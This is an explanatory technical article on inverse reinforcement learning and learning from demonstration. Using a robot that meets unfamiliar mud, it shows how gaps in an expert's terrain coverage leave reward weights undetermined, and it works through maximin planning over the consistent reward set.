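# Safe policies from imperfect expert data: how the expert's coverage of terrain and features limits the agent

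## Learning from an expert, and what happens at unfamiliar terrain

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, on records of an expert doing the task. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Suppose a wheeled robot has learned from recordings of a person driving it over dirt and grass. At a new site, a strip of mud lies between the robot and its goal. The recordings include no drives through mud or around it, because the training site had none. Whether the robot should cross, go round, or stop and call someone depends on what the recordings can justify, which may be less than it seems even when they contain many successful drives.

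The off-road planner in *Learning Autonomy* (2025) learns a driver's preferences from as little as 5 to 10 minutes of driving, for use in conditions that include mud, rock and water. A drive that short can easily miss one of these conditions.

### States, policies and rewards

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's situation (here, the robot's position and the ground under it), and an action is a choice open to the agent, such as driving north. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. The Markov assumption is that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives a two-state example in which the action "move" succeeds with probability 0.8 from hard ground and 0.6 from sand, however long the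 agent has already been stuck.

Each state also has a reward, a number for how desirable it is, and the agent aims for a high total. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that gives the action or mix of actions the agent takes in each state.

What the designer usually lacks is the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving as their case. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else, and the two authors, both competent drivers, doubted that they could write down the right trade-off. They assume instead that the reward depends on a handful of measured properties, called features. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s) of k numbers between 0 and 1. For the robot k is 3, with one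 entry each for dirt, grass and mud, so a muddy state has φ(s) = (0, 0, 1). The reward is then

R(s) = w·φ(s),

where the reward weights w measure how good or bad one unit of each feature is. Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum, and the value of a policy becomes

E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy is expected to accumulate. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected discounted reward under every w, even if they follow different paths.

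A small route-planning problem illustrates this. At the training site, the expert can reach the goal by 6 steps of dirt or 4 steps of grass, and takes the dirt. At the deployment site, the robot can reach the goal by 10 steps of dirt, or by 4 steps of dirt and 2 of mud. The robot has a correct map and its actions never fail. Every route ends at the goal, which has reward 0, so discounting is unnecessary (γ = 1) and the feature expectations are step counts.

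| Site | Route | Dirt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Taken by the expert | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | Open to the expert, not taken | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Deployment | Long way round | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment | Through the mud | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose each step on dirt carries a penalty of 1. If each step on mud also carries a penalty of 1, the muddy route totals 6 and the long way round totals 10, so the robot should take the muddy route. If each step on mud carries a penalty of 50, perhaps because mud ruins the motors, the muddy route totals 104. The expert's drive is equally compatible with both penalties for mud.

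### Copying actions and inferring rewards

There are two broad ways to use the expert's drives. Behaviour cloning copies the actions. It treats each demonstrated pair of state and action as a training example and adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the expert's actions likely, by minimising

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | s)]

over the recorded pairs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give a version in which the policy also receives the recent history and a description of the task. They point out a limitation that all variants share: training covers the demonstrated states only, and a low error on those states does not guarantee success once the robot drives itself. (Its own small errors can carry it to states the expert never visited, a problem with a literature of its own.) At the edge of the mud a cloned policy will still output some action.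 Nothing in L(θ) ever constrained what that action should be.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries instead to recover the reward that the expert was pursuing, and then plans with it. Ng and Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward transfers to new conditions better than a list of actions does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a change in how noisily the robot's actions work can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward intact. The survey adds that for new states, the learned reward probably "simply needs to be extended". The word "simply" is optimistic, because extending the reward is the whole problem for the robot at the mud.

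Inferring the reward is also difficult before any mud appears, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every terrain has weight 0, for example, all routes are equally good, so the expert's route over dirt is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no amount of observation, in any number of environments, can rule this reward out. Observation also can't determine the scale of the weights, since −1 for dirt and −2 for grass lead to the same choices as −10 and −20.

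Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial. They take seriously only the ambiguity that arises when the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. With weights of −1 for dirt and −2 for grass, the expert's dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8. With weights of −1 and −10, the scores are −6 and −40. The expert takes the dirt in both cases. But if the same expert had to choose between 12 steps of dirt and 2 of grass, the expert would take the grass under the first pair of weights (−4 against −12) and the dirt under the second (−12 against −20). A second environment can therefore remove ambiguity left by the first, and Amin and Singh suggest asking the operator of a vehicle to drive through several terrains.

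How much ambiguity about the reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models the ambiguity that remains even with infinite data, and observes that it is often harmless, since a planner needs only some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. It does little harm at the training site, where nearly every weight vector that fits the expert's choice sends the robot along the dirt (the zero vector makes all routes equally good). At the deployment site, however, weight vectors that fit that choice equally well send the robot along different routes. Several methods for safe learning therefore keep the whole set of weights that fit the demonstrations, called the consistent reward set, instead of choosing one.

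### Three ways in which expert data are imperfect

Experts make mistakes. The person driving the robot may have preferred dirt out of habit, on a site where grass was the better surface. More recordings of the same person would not correct this, because they only help the algorithm estimate the habit more precisely. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance ceiling, since an algorithm that assumes a flawless expert reproduces the expert's flaws and can at best match the expert through imitation. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that some methods respond by adjusting the expert's influence during training according to how reliable the data seem.

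Data can also be scarce, and for scarcity more recordings are exactly the right remedy. Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over m recorded drives, and they prove how many drives suffice. To get within a tolerance τ of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, in the same environment, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (τ(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

With three features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward when rewards never exceed 1), the bound is about 2,900 drives. Even in the worst case, that many drives is enough to guarantee performance close to the expert's without learning w.

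The last kind of imperfection is that the data omit part of the world. Averaging over more drives does not help here. Every drive at the training site contributes exactly 0 to the mud entry of the feature expectations, and 0 is the correct value, so there is no sampling error to reduce. The robot lacks the weight on mud, and the drives provide no evidence about it because that weight is multiplied by 0 in every comparison the expert faced. Grass is an avoided feature. It was available to the expert, who did not choose it, and that choice is some evidence about its weight. Mud is an unseen feature, absent from the demonstration environment, so the expert could neither choose nor avoid it. The coverage of the data, meaning the states, actions and features on which they carry evidence, therefore includes grass but not mud.

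A robot-arm experiment in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) shows both scarcity and omission. The experimenters recorded demonstrations with a green ball at varying start positions and held back 25 positions for testing. Going from 12 demonstrations to 200 filled in the interior, reducing the median distance from a test ball to the nearest training ball from 19 mm to 5 mm. But 9 test positions fell outside the area spanned by the training balls at 12 demonstrations, and 5 still did at both 50 and 200, all of them at the edges of the camera's view. Those positions were still near ones the arm had practised on, whereas mud has no such neighbours if the feature vector treats it as a separate category.

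Lin and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of repetition against variety, reported in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one experiment they recorded 120 demonstrations of a task in each of 32 environments, trained behaviour-cloning policies on subsets of the data, and tested each policy in 8 environments not used in training. Adding environments kept improving the scores, even with the total number of demonstrations held constant. Adding demonstrations within each environment helped only at first, and policies trained on half of the recordings did about as well as policies trained on all of them. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) cite other robot experiments in which performance also depended on the diversity of scenes. They have an interest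 in this conclusion because the paper presents their company's dataset, which they built for diversity, but they did not run the experiments they cite.

Policies can sometimes succeed in settings the expert never demonstrated. With 32 environments and 50 demonstrations in each, Lin and colleagues' policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. This is probably because a new kitchen shares most of its visible properties with old ones, and the new objects always belonged to a familiar category, such as bottles or computer mice. Whether mud counts as covered similarly depends on how the robot represents it. A robot that measured softness and wetness might have relevant evidence from soft dirt and wet grass, whereas a robot with a separate entry for mud would have none.

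A better algorithm alone does not make up for missing data either. Gao and colleagues make this point about offline reinforcement learning, which trains on logged actions and their outcomes. If the logs contain no successful insertion of a cup, a method may never learn the right adjustment from more failed attempts. It can generalise from what the logs support, but beyond that it needs new evidence or an extra assumption. Methods for handling unfamiliar terrain differ mainly in the assumption they add.

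### What "safe" means here

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) study a larger version of the robot's problem in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*. Their expert demonstrates on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and their agent must then plan on a 50 × 50 grid with five. They call a policy safe if it is robust to misspecified rewards and the side effects they cause, meaning that it still does acceptably if the reward the agent has inferred is wrong. "Safe" has that meaning from here on.

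Two of the paper's reviewers objected to this usage in reviews published by the NeurIPS conference in 2018. One called the phrase "safe policies" quite misleading because safety in reinforcement learning, control and robotics concerns exploration, that is, whether the agent avoids dangerous states. This reviewer suggested "robustness to misaligned goals" as a clearer label. Another objected more mildly that the paper was about robust policy learning, while "safe learning" suggests meeting safety criteria during training.

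Safe exploration is a different problem. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states it as a constraint on every episode of learning. The policy used in each episode must keep its expected cost within a budget d, though it may earn little reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly, which fails this test however well the robot eventually drives. Wendl and colleagues' agent also has to learn how the world responds to its actions, whereas the robot at the mud knows exactly where each route leads but not what the mud is worth.

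The reviewers were right that the word invites confusion. The first reviewer's claim that the AI-safety sense is largely non-technical or popular is harder to accept. Two years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had set out both senses as technical research problems, using an office-cleaning robot as the example. The robot has the wrong objective if it knocks over a vase because the objective omits vases, and it explores unsafely if it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet to see what happens. The paper lists a robot that carries its office habits onto a factory floor as a separate problem, distributional shift. The mud example is partly a wrong objective and partly distributional shift, since that robot's objective has no justified entry for mud because its training site had none. It is not unsafe exploration, because the robot can choose a route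 before it moves.

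## What demonstrations reveal about each feature

If the expert drives reasonably well, choosing 6 steps of dirt over 4 of grass rules out some reward weights and leaves the rest in the consistent reward set. How tightly the set constrains each weight depends on the options the expert had.

### The consistent reward set

The definition that Huang and colleagues give needs the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, and a slack ε, which is an upper limit on how much reward the expert gave up compared with the best available policy. A weight vector w belongs to the set if

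μ_E·w ≥ μ·w − ε for every achievable μ,

where μ is achievable if some policy at the training site has those feature expectations. In other words, under w the expert could not have done better by more than ε. Each weight must also lie between −1 and 1, which limits the scale that observation cannot determine.

Each achievable μ gives one linear inequality, which is satisfied by the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary. The set contains the weight vectors that satisfy every inequality, so it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two vectors in the set is also in it. There are infinitely many inequalities because a policy can mix routes at random, but a program can test a candidate w without listing them. It plans the best policy under w and compares it with the expert's. If the planned policy scores higher under w by more than ε, then w is not in the set, because it violates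 the inequality for that policy's μ.

Write d, g and u for the weights on dirt, grass and mud. With ε = 0.5, the expert's choice comes down to

6d ≥ 4g − 0.5.

If d = −0.5, the dirt route scores −3, so g can be at most −0.625. This upper limit on g changes with d because the expert only compared the two. The inequality also means d can't be below −0.75, because g can't be below −1 and even the worst possible grass would then outscore the dirt by more than the slack. The mud weight u does not appear in the inequality, so it can take any value from −1 to 1.

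### Used, avoided and unseen features

Rearranging the definition as (μ_E − μ)·w ≥ −ε makes the pattern easier to see. Each weight is multiplied by the expert's total for that feature minus another policy's total. For dirt, which the expert used, the difference is 6 − 0, and because it is positive, it limits how bad dirt can be. For grass, which the expert avoided, the difference is 0 − 4, which limits how good grass can be. For mud it is 0 − 0, so this comparison doesn't limit mud's weight. A method that returns a single reward must still give mud a weight (maximum-entropy fitting gives it 0), but that weight comes from the method rather than the demonstrations.

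Driving over a feature is not enough to learn about it, either. Suppose both routes at the training site had started with 2 steps of gravel. Every recording would include gravel, but the difference between the routes would be 2 − 2 = 0. The robot would learn as little about gravel as about mud, even though gravel would be counted among the terrain types covered in the recordings.

Other kinds of feedback have the same limit. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers demonstrations, comparisons between two drives, corrections and emergency stops. If the person giving the feedback is perfectly rational, each kind reduces to inequalities w·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the feature totals of the preferred and rejected drives. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, because one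 demonstration implies many inequalities, but comparisons left the smallest set when queries were unlimited. Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, feedback from a site without mud would leave the reward for mud ambiguous.

### How much slack to allow

Slack allows for the expert's mistakes only if it is large enough. Suppose the true weights are d = −0.5 and g = −0.3. The dirt route then scores −3 and the grass route −1.2, so the expert lost 1.8 by taking the dirt. With ε = 0.5, the set requires g to be at most −0.625, which excludes the true weights, so a guarantee that holds for every reward in the set may not hold for the true one. With ε = 2, the limit on g rises to −0.25 and the set includes the true weights, but it is also larger.

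| Slack ε | Highest g if d = −0.5 | Share of all (d, g) pairs left | Includes d = −0.5, g = −0.3 | Range of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 50% | No | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.625 | 54% | No | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 67% | Yes | −1 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | Yes | −1 to 1 |

At ε = 10, the demonstration excludes nothing, because 10 is the most the expert could have lost. No value of ε narrows the range of u. Slack allows for mistakes, and the expert made no choice about mud that could have been a mistake.

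The same slack is also stricter for large weights than for small ones. Weights of d = −0.5 and g = −0.1 imply that the expert lost 2.6, which exceeds the slack of ε = 0.5. Dividing both weights by ten leaves every choice between routes unchanged but reduces the loss to 0.26, which is within the slack. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) deal with this by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. They also state that any such method must assume the declared slack is not so low that it rules out the rewards the method is meant to find. A single expert's drives can't confirm this assumption.

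One response is to grade each reward by the expert's loss under it rather than simply accept or reject it, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) do in *Reward Compatibility*. The loss is 1.8 for the true weights above. In their example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake explains this choice much better than a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, but a set that allows the expert no loss rejects both. Grading separates the two, though a guarantee still requires deciding how large a loss is plausible.

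### Combining experts from different sites

What the robot needs is an expert who faced a choice about mud. Suppose another driver, at another site, took 5 steps of mud when 5 steps of dirt were available. With ε = 0.5 this gives 5u ≥ 5d − 0.5, or

u ≥ d − 0.1.

This can settle the choice at the deployment site. If d = −0.2, the long way round scores −2. The muddy route could score anything from −2.8 to 1.2 without the mud driver's demonstration, but it scores at least −1.4 with it, so crossing is better for every remaining value of u. The demonstration also rules out the earlier worry that mud might be 50 times as bad as dirt, because on the present scale that would mean d = −0.02 and u = −1, and the mud driver would have lost 4.9.

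Huang and colleagues generalize this way of combining experts. Each expert has their own environment and slack, and a weight vector must satisfy every expert's inequalities. In a pole-balancing task, adding an expert who had practised near a yellow block let the agent pass a block it had previously avoided.

Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for one more expert in the same environment to shrink the set of rewards that fit the experts. Suppose the earlier experts visited N different pairs of state and action, and the new expert spends a share α of its (discounted) time outside those pairs. The set is certain to shrink if the new expert's slack is below α/N. This is because a reward that pays 1/N for each pair already visited and nothing elsewhere fits the earlier experts perfectly. Under that reward the new expert falls α/N short of the optimum, so a smaller slack rules it out.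 With N = 50 and α = 0.2, the slack would have to be below 0.004, which is demanding even when all the rewards sum to 1. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with the right coverage, imperfect experts can together narrow the set to rewards that fit an optimal expert, even if none of them is close to optimal.

Experts can also contradict each other. Suppose a third driver takes 6 steps of grass where 4 steps of dirt were available, so that 6g ≥ 4d − 0.5. This driver seems to have the opposite taste from the original expert, but the zero vector satisfies every expert, so the intersection is never empty. Together the two inequalities require d ≥ −0.25, which pushes the weights towards indifference or a liking for driving. If the designer also knows from fuel bills that d ≤ −0.3, no weights remain.

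That result indicates that at least one expert's slack is too low. Under the true weights (d = −0.5 and g = −0.3), the grass driver made the best choice and the original expert lost 1.8. If the designer raises the original expert's slack to 2 and leaves the grass driver's at 0.5, then at d = −0.5 the grass weight must lie between about −0.42 and −0.25. This range includes the true value and is much narrower than the range from either expert alone.

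All of this requires the experts to have the same weights. If the mud driver was in a tracked vehicle, u ≥ d − 0.1 may be true for that vehicle but badly wrong for a wheeled robot whose motors mud would ruin. The intersection would then exclude the robot's true reward. The designer would see no contradiction, because the mud driver is the only source of evidence about mud.

### Which rewards carry over to a new environment

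Much of the theory on this question assumes an expert who chooses somewhat randomly, in a known way, and takes better routes more often. This assumption is convenient because the frequencies then measure how much better a route is. If such an expert takes the dirt 90% of the time, and the randomness is at its standard setting, the inequality becomes the equation 6d − 4g = ln 9, or about 2.2.

Even so, some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimator can remove it using the expert's behaviour alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly which differences between rewards cannot be detected from that behaviour when the environment is fixed. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The other is any change to the reward in places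 the expert never goes.

A second environment can remove the first kind of ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two experts with the same reward in environments where actions have different effects. The researchers build a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors, and prove that the experts' policies determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, so the two policies did not determine the reward. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the policies determined the weights exactly.

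Determining the whole reward is more than a robot needs, however. Rolland and colleagues also prove that rewards learned from some environments are certain to work in a new one exactly when an expert in the new environment would add no further information about the reward. For the robot, with experts who choose randomly in the known way, this is simple arithmetic. The choice at the deployment site depends on 6d − 2u. The original expert's drives measure 6d − 4g, and the mud driver's measure u − d. No combination of those two measurements gives 6d − 2u. But if an expert somewhere chose between 3 steps of dirt and 1, that would measure 2d, and

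6d − 2u = 2(2d) − 2(u − d).

With that expert and the mud driver, the robot could choose correctly without knowing anything about grass.

Rolland and colleagues assume that the expert's behaviour is known in every state. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't, so their result fits missing terrain better. They show that each environment reveals only certain directions in the space of weights, and that unreachable states reveal nothing. After n rounds of m demonstrations each, their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nm). The second depends on the directions that matter in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, and it doesn't shrink however many demonstrations the expert gives. For the robot, the mud weight is such a direction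 until someone drives at a site with mud.

Villin and colleagues measured this on small random problems with 20 states, using simulated experts. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments differed about equally, learning from one of them gave a worst-case loss of 0.18, and rotating through all ten gave 0.03. Their own method, which asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most, did barely better than rotating. It helped more when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, with a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for rotating and 0.24 for a single environment. The simulated experts behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so these figures probably overstate how well the methods work.

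The requirement can also be stated as a ratio. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) divides how often the best policy in the new environment visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the original data, and assumes this ratio has an upper limit. If the best route crosses mud and the original data contain none, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

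### When the data also leave the map incomplete

So far, the robot has had a correct map of the training site. Without one, it knows where the expert's route led but not where other routes would have led. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that no amount of data can then determine the set of rewards that fit the expert, because whether a reward fits depends on what the untried actions would have done. They instead bracket this set between an inner set of rewards that fit under every map compatible with the data and an outer set of rewards that fit under at least one. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both cautiously, so that with high probability the true set lies between the estimates even when data are limited. Rewards in the inner estimate then fit the expert, rewards outside the outer estimate don't, and the data don't determine whether those in between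 fit.

The inner set is disappointing if the only data come from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Every reward in it must give the expert's action at least as high a value as any other action in that state. Consider an expert who crosses one step of rough grass to save ten steps of dirt. The natural explanation is that grass is worse than dirt but the detour is long. The data don't show that the dirt leads to a detour, so the algorithm leaves this explanation out of the inner set. Using the rewards that remain is close to copying the expert. Logs from a driver who explored the alternatives, even a bad driver, would fix the problem by showing where the dirt leads, but they still wouldn't reveal the value of mud.

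Large environments also make it harder to learn which rewards fit the expert's behavior, as Lazzati and colleagues show in the 2025 paper with a one-step problem. In each of S states, the expert picks action 1, which gives a reward of θ, or action 2, which gives 0. If the expert always picks action 1, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it picks action 2 in just one state, only θ = 0 fits. Learning the exact set therefore requires seeing the expert's action in every state. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same lower bound for sets with slack, but the two sets can then be almost identical. With 1,000 equally likely states and a slack of 0.01, θ can range from −0.01 to 1 if the expert always picks action 1, and from −0.01001 to 1 if it picks action 2 in one state. Slack therefore makes the set less sensitive to a single odd choice, which is a reason to allow some even for a very good expert. Their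 own solution is to test one candidate reward at a time instead of computing the whole set.

A planner can also accept that several rewards will still fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much this ambiguity reduces performance in a given application, then optimise for the worst of those rewards. Their algorithm decides which of two policies is better, as the robot must at the mud.

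## Planning for the worst reward the demonstrations allow

The robot at the mud has many reward weights that fit the expert's drives, but it can take only one route. Huang and colleagues pick the policy that does best under the worst of those weights. Write W for the consistent reward set and F for the set of feature expectations that policies can achieve at the deployment site. Their problem is

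max_{μ ∈ F} min_{w ∈ W} w·μ,

and a policy that solves it is a maximin policy.

The formula describes a game in which the agent picks a policy, and a hypothetical adversary who knows the policy then picks the weights in W that give it the lowest score. Planning against this adversary guarantees that, if the true weights are in W, the agent's expected reward is at least the value of the game.

Sometimes the agent does best by randomising. Suppose one route scores 100 under some weights and 40 under others, and a second route scores 40 and 100. Either route alone guarantees only 40, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip guarantees an expected score of 70, though a single drive can still score 40.

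The game can also be written as a linear program:

maximise z, subject to μ ∈ F and z ≤ w·μ for every w ∈ W.

Here z is the score that the policy guarantees. The route example is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the muddy route, so that it expects to drive 10 − 6p steps of dirt and 2p of mud. For a fixed policy, w·μ is lowest at a corner of W, and with ε = 0.5 there are eight corners. Whatever p is, the lowest score comes from d = −0.75, g = −1 and u = −1, which gives

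z = −7.5 + 2.5p.

The best choice is p = 1, so the maximin policy drives through the mud. This guarantees −5, whereas the long way round guarantees −7.5. The long way round does worse because the worst-case weights penalize dirt too, and it has six more steps of dirt.

In larger problems F and W can each have exponentially many corners, so no program can list them all.

### The exact algorithm

Huang and colleagues' first algorithm solves the linear program without listing its constraints. It builds separation oracles from a solver that finds the best policy for a known reward. A separation oracle for a convex set takes a point and either confirms that the point is in the set or returns an inequality that the point violates and every member of the set satisfies.

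The oracle for rewards uses the solver to run the membership test for W at the training site. If a candidate w fails, the planned policy that beat the expert gives the violated inequality. For example, with d = −0.5 and g = −0.2, the dirt route scores −3 and the grass route −0.8. This gap of 2.2 exceeds ε = 0.5, so the oracle rejects these weights and returns the inequality 6d − 4g + 0.5 ≥ 0, which also rules out many other weights.

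The oracle for policies has to decide whether any policy at the deployment site has the feature expectations μ. The solver can't check this directly, but it can find the highest achievable score under any given w. A classical theorem in combinatorial optimisation, the equivalence of separation and optimisation, shows that this is enough. The oracle searches for weights under which μ would outscore every real policy. For example, suppose μ represents reaching the goal with 4 steps of dirt and no mud. If dirt and mud both have weight −1, μ scores −4, but the best real route scores −6, so no policy achieves μ. If the search finds no such weights, μ is achievable.

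The algorithm combines the two oracles to test a candidate pair (μ, z):

1. Check that μ is achievable. If it isn't, return the inequality from the oracle for policies.
2. Find the weights w* in W that minimise w·μ, using the oracle for rewards.
3. Accept the pair if z ≤ w*·μ. Otherwise, return z ≤ w*·μ as the violated constraint.

The ellipsoid method uses these answers to find the best pair. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every solution and tests the centre. If the test fails, the returned inequality shows which side of the centre to discard, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. If the ellipsoid becomes too small to contain a solution, no solution exists. Repeating the search for different targets z gives the maximum.

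The result is a vector of feature expectations, μ*, but the robot needs a policy. To confirm that μ* was achievable, the oracle called the solver on a series of weight vectors, and each call produced a policy. Huang and colleagues use the known result that μ* must be a weighted average of these policies' feature expectations. Another linear program finds the averaging weights. The robot uses them as probabilities to draw one policy before it sets off, then follows that policy to the end. Abbeel and Ng mix policies the same way.

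Theorem 1 of the paper states that this procedure finds the maximin policy exactly, in time polynomial in the number of bits needed to describe the problem. In practice it is slow, because testing one point requires further ellipsoid searches, each with many calls to the solver. The researchers used a second algorithm for the experiments.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

The second algorithm plays the game over T rounds and averages the results. In round t, the agent chooses the policy π_t whose feature expectations μ_t maximise

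(w_1 + … + w_{t−1} + p_t)·μ,

and the adversary chooses the weights w_t in W that minimise

w·(μ_1 + … + μ_{t−1} + q_t).

Each player therefore responds to everything the other has done so far, plus a random perturbation, p_t or q_t, whose entries lie between 0 and k√T. Without the perturbation, the opponent could predict a player's choices and exploit them. The output is a policy that picks one of π_1, …, π_T with equal probability.

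The proof bounds each player's regret, which is the difference between what the player earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. With probability at least 1 − ξ for each player, the regret is at most

B = k²√T (3 + 2√ln(1/ξ)).

The adversary's small regret means that the averaged policy's worst-case total is at most B below the total the agent actually earned. The agent's small regret means that what it earned is at most B below what the best single policy would have earned against the same weights. That policy would have earned at least T times the maximin value. Dividing the combined shortfall, 2B, by T gives Theorem 2: with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the averaged policy's guarantee is below the maximin value by at most

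k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T.

This bound is very loose. For five features, ξ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, it requires about ten million rounds. The proof also assumes that a policy's feature expectations sum to at most k. With one feature per terrain and a discount factor of 0.95, as in the gridworld experiment, they can sum to almost 20, which raises the required number of rounds to roughly 24 million. Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds, for which even the original bound allows an error of 4.6 when reaching the goal is worth 10. In a timing test with 25 features on a 50 × 50 grid, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer. The algorithm seems to need far fewer rounds than the bound requires, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the policies it produced in the experiments.

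Large environments rarely have exact solvers, so the supplement extends the result to solvers that come within a chosen tolerance η of the best policy. An approximate solver can miss the policy that would rule out a bad w, so the test for rewards accepts some weights slightly outside W. The test can also accept two weight vectors and reject their midpoint. Multiplying an accepted w by ε/(ε + η) brings it back inside W, because a fixed slack is less strict for smaller weights. The final guarantee falls by at most 4c, where c is a tolerance the designer chooses.

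### How this differs from apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is meant to do as well as the expert. The algorithm repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then plans a new policy for those weights. When the margin is small enough, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, and so nearly the same value.

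Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that this guarantee has an unwelcome side: the agent does almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. They turn the problem into a game,

max_μ min_w (w·μ − w·μ_E),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and can flip the sign of the bad ones. In return, the agent never does worse than the expert, apart from estimation error, and may do much better.

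Their game is so similar to the maximin problem that a NeurIPS reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper couldn't see why the two would give different policies. The paper illustrates the difference with an example that has two routes and two possible reward weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. The expert takes the top route, and the slack is ε = 25.

| Route | Score under w₁ | Score under w₂ | Worst score | Worst score relative to the expert |
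|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

Both weight vectors are consistent with the expert's choice, since the expert loses nothing under w₁ and loses 20 under w₂. Apprenticeship learning returns the top route, because the bottom route would be 10 worse than the expert under w₁. The maximin policy is the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. The methods disagree because Syed and Schapire measure the agent against the expert, while Huang and colleagues measure it against zero.

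The advantage in this example comes entirely from the slack ε. In the expert's own environment, every consistent w satisfies w·μ ≤ w·μ_E + ε, so no policy's worst score can exceed the expert's by more than ε. With ε = 0, copying the expert would be a maximin policy. The maximin approach is more useful in a new environment, where the expert's feature expectations are a poor standard. At the deployment site, for instance, the agent cannot match the expert's 6 steps of dirt.

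Syed and Schapire also describe a version for when no expert is available. Setting μ_E to zero gives the policy with the best worst-case value over all the allowed weights, which is maximin planning without demonstrations. Huang and colleagues use the demonstrations to narrow the set of weights, which makes the computation harder. Syed and Schapire's set has only k corners, so their algorithm can keep one number per feature, and the number of rounds it needs grows with ln k. The consistent reward set can have exponentially many corners, which rules out the same technique. The bound for follow-the-perturbed-leader grows with k⁴.

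### The gridworld and cart-pole experiments

In the gridworld, the expert was a computed optimal policy. The four terrain types covered equal shares of the expert's 10 × 10 grid and had weights of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, and the goal was worth 10. On the agent's 50 × 50 grid, an unseen fifth type, shown in red, covered 20% of the squares. Huang and colleagues compared the maximin policy with a baseline that had the correct weights for the four familiar terrains and a random weight between −1 and 0 for the red terrain.

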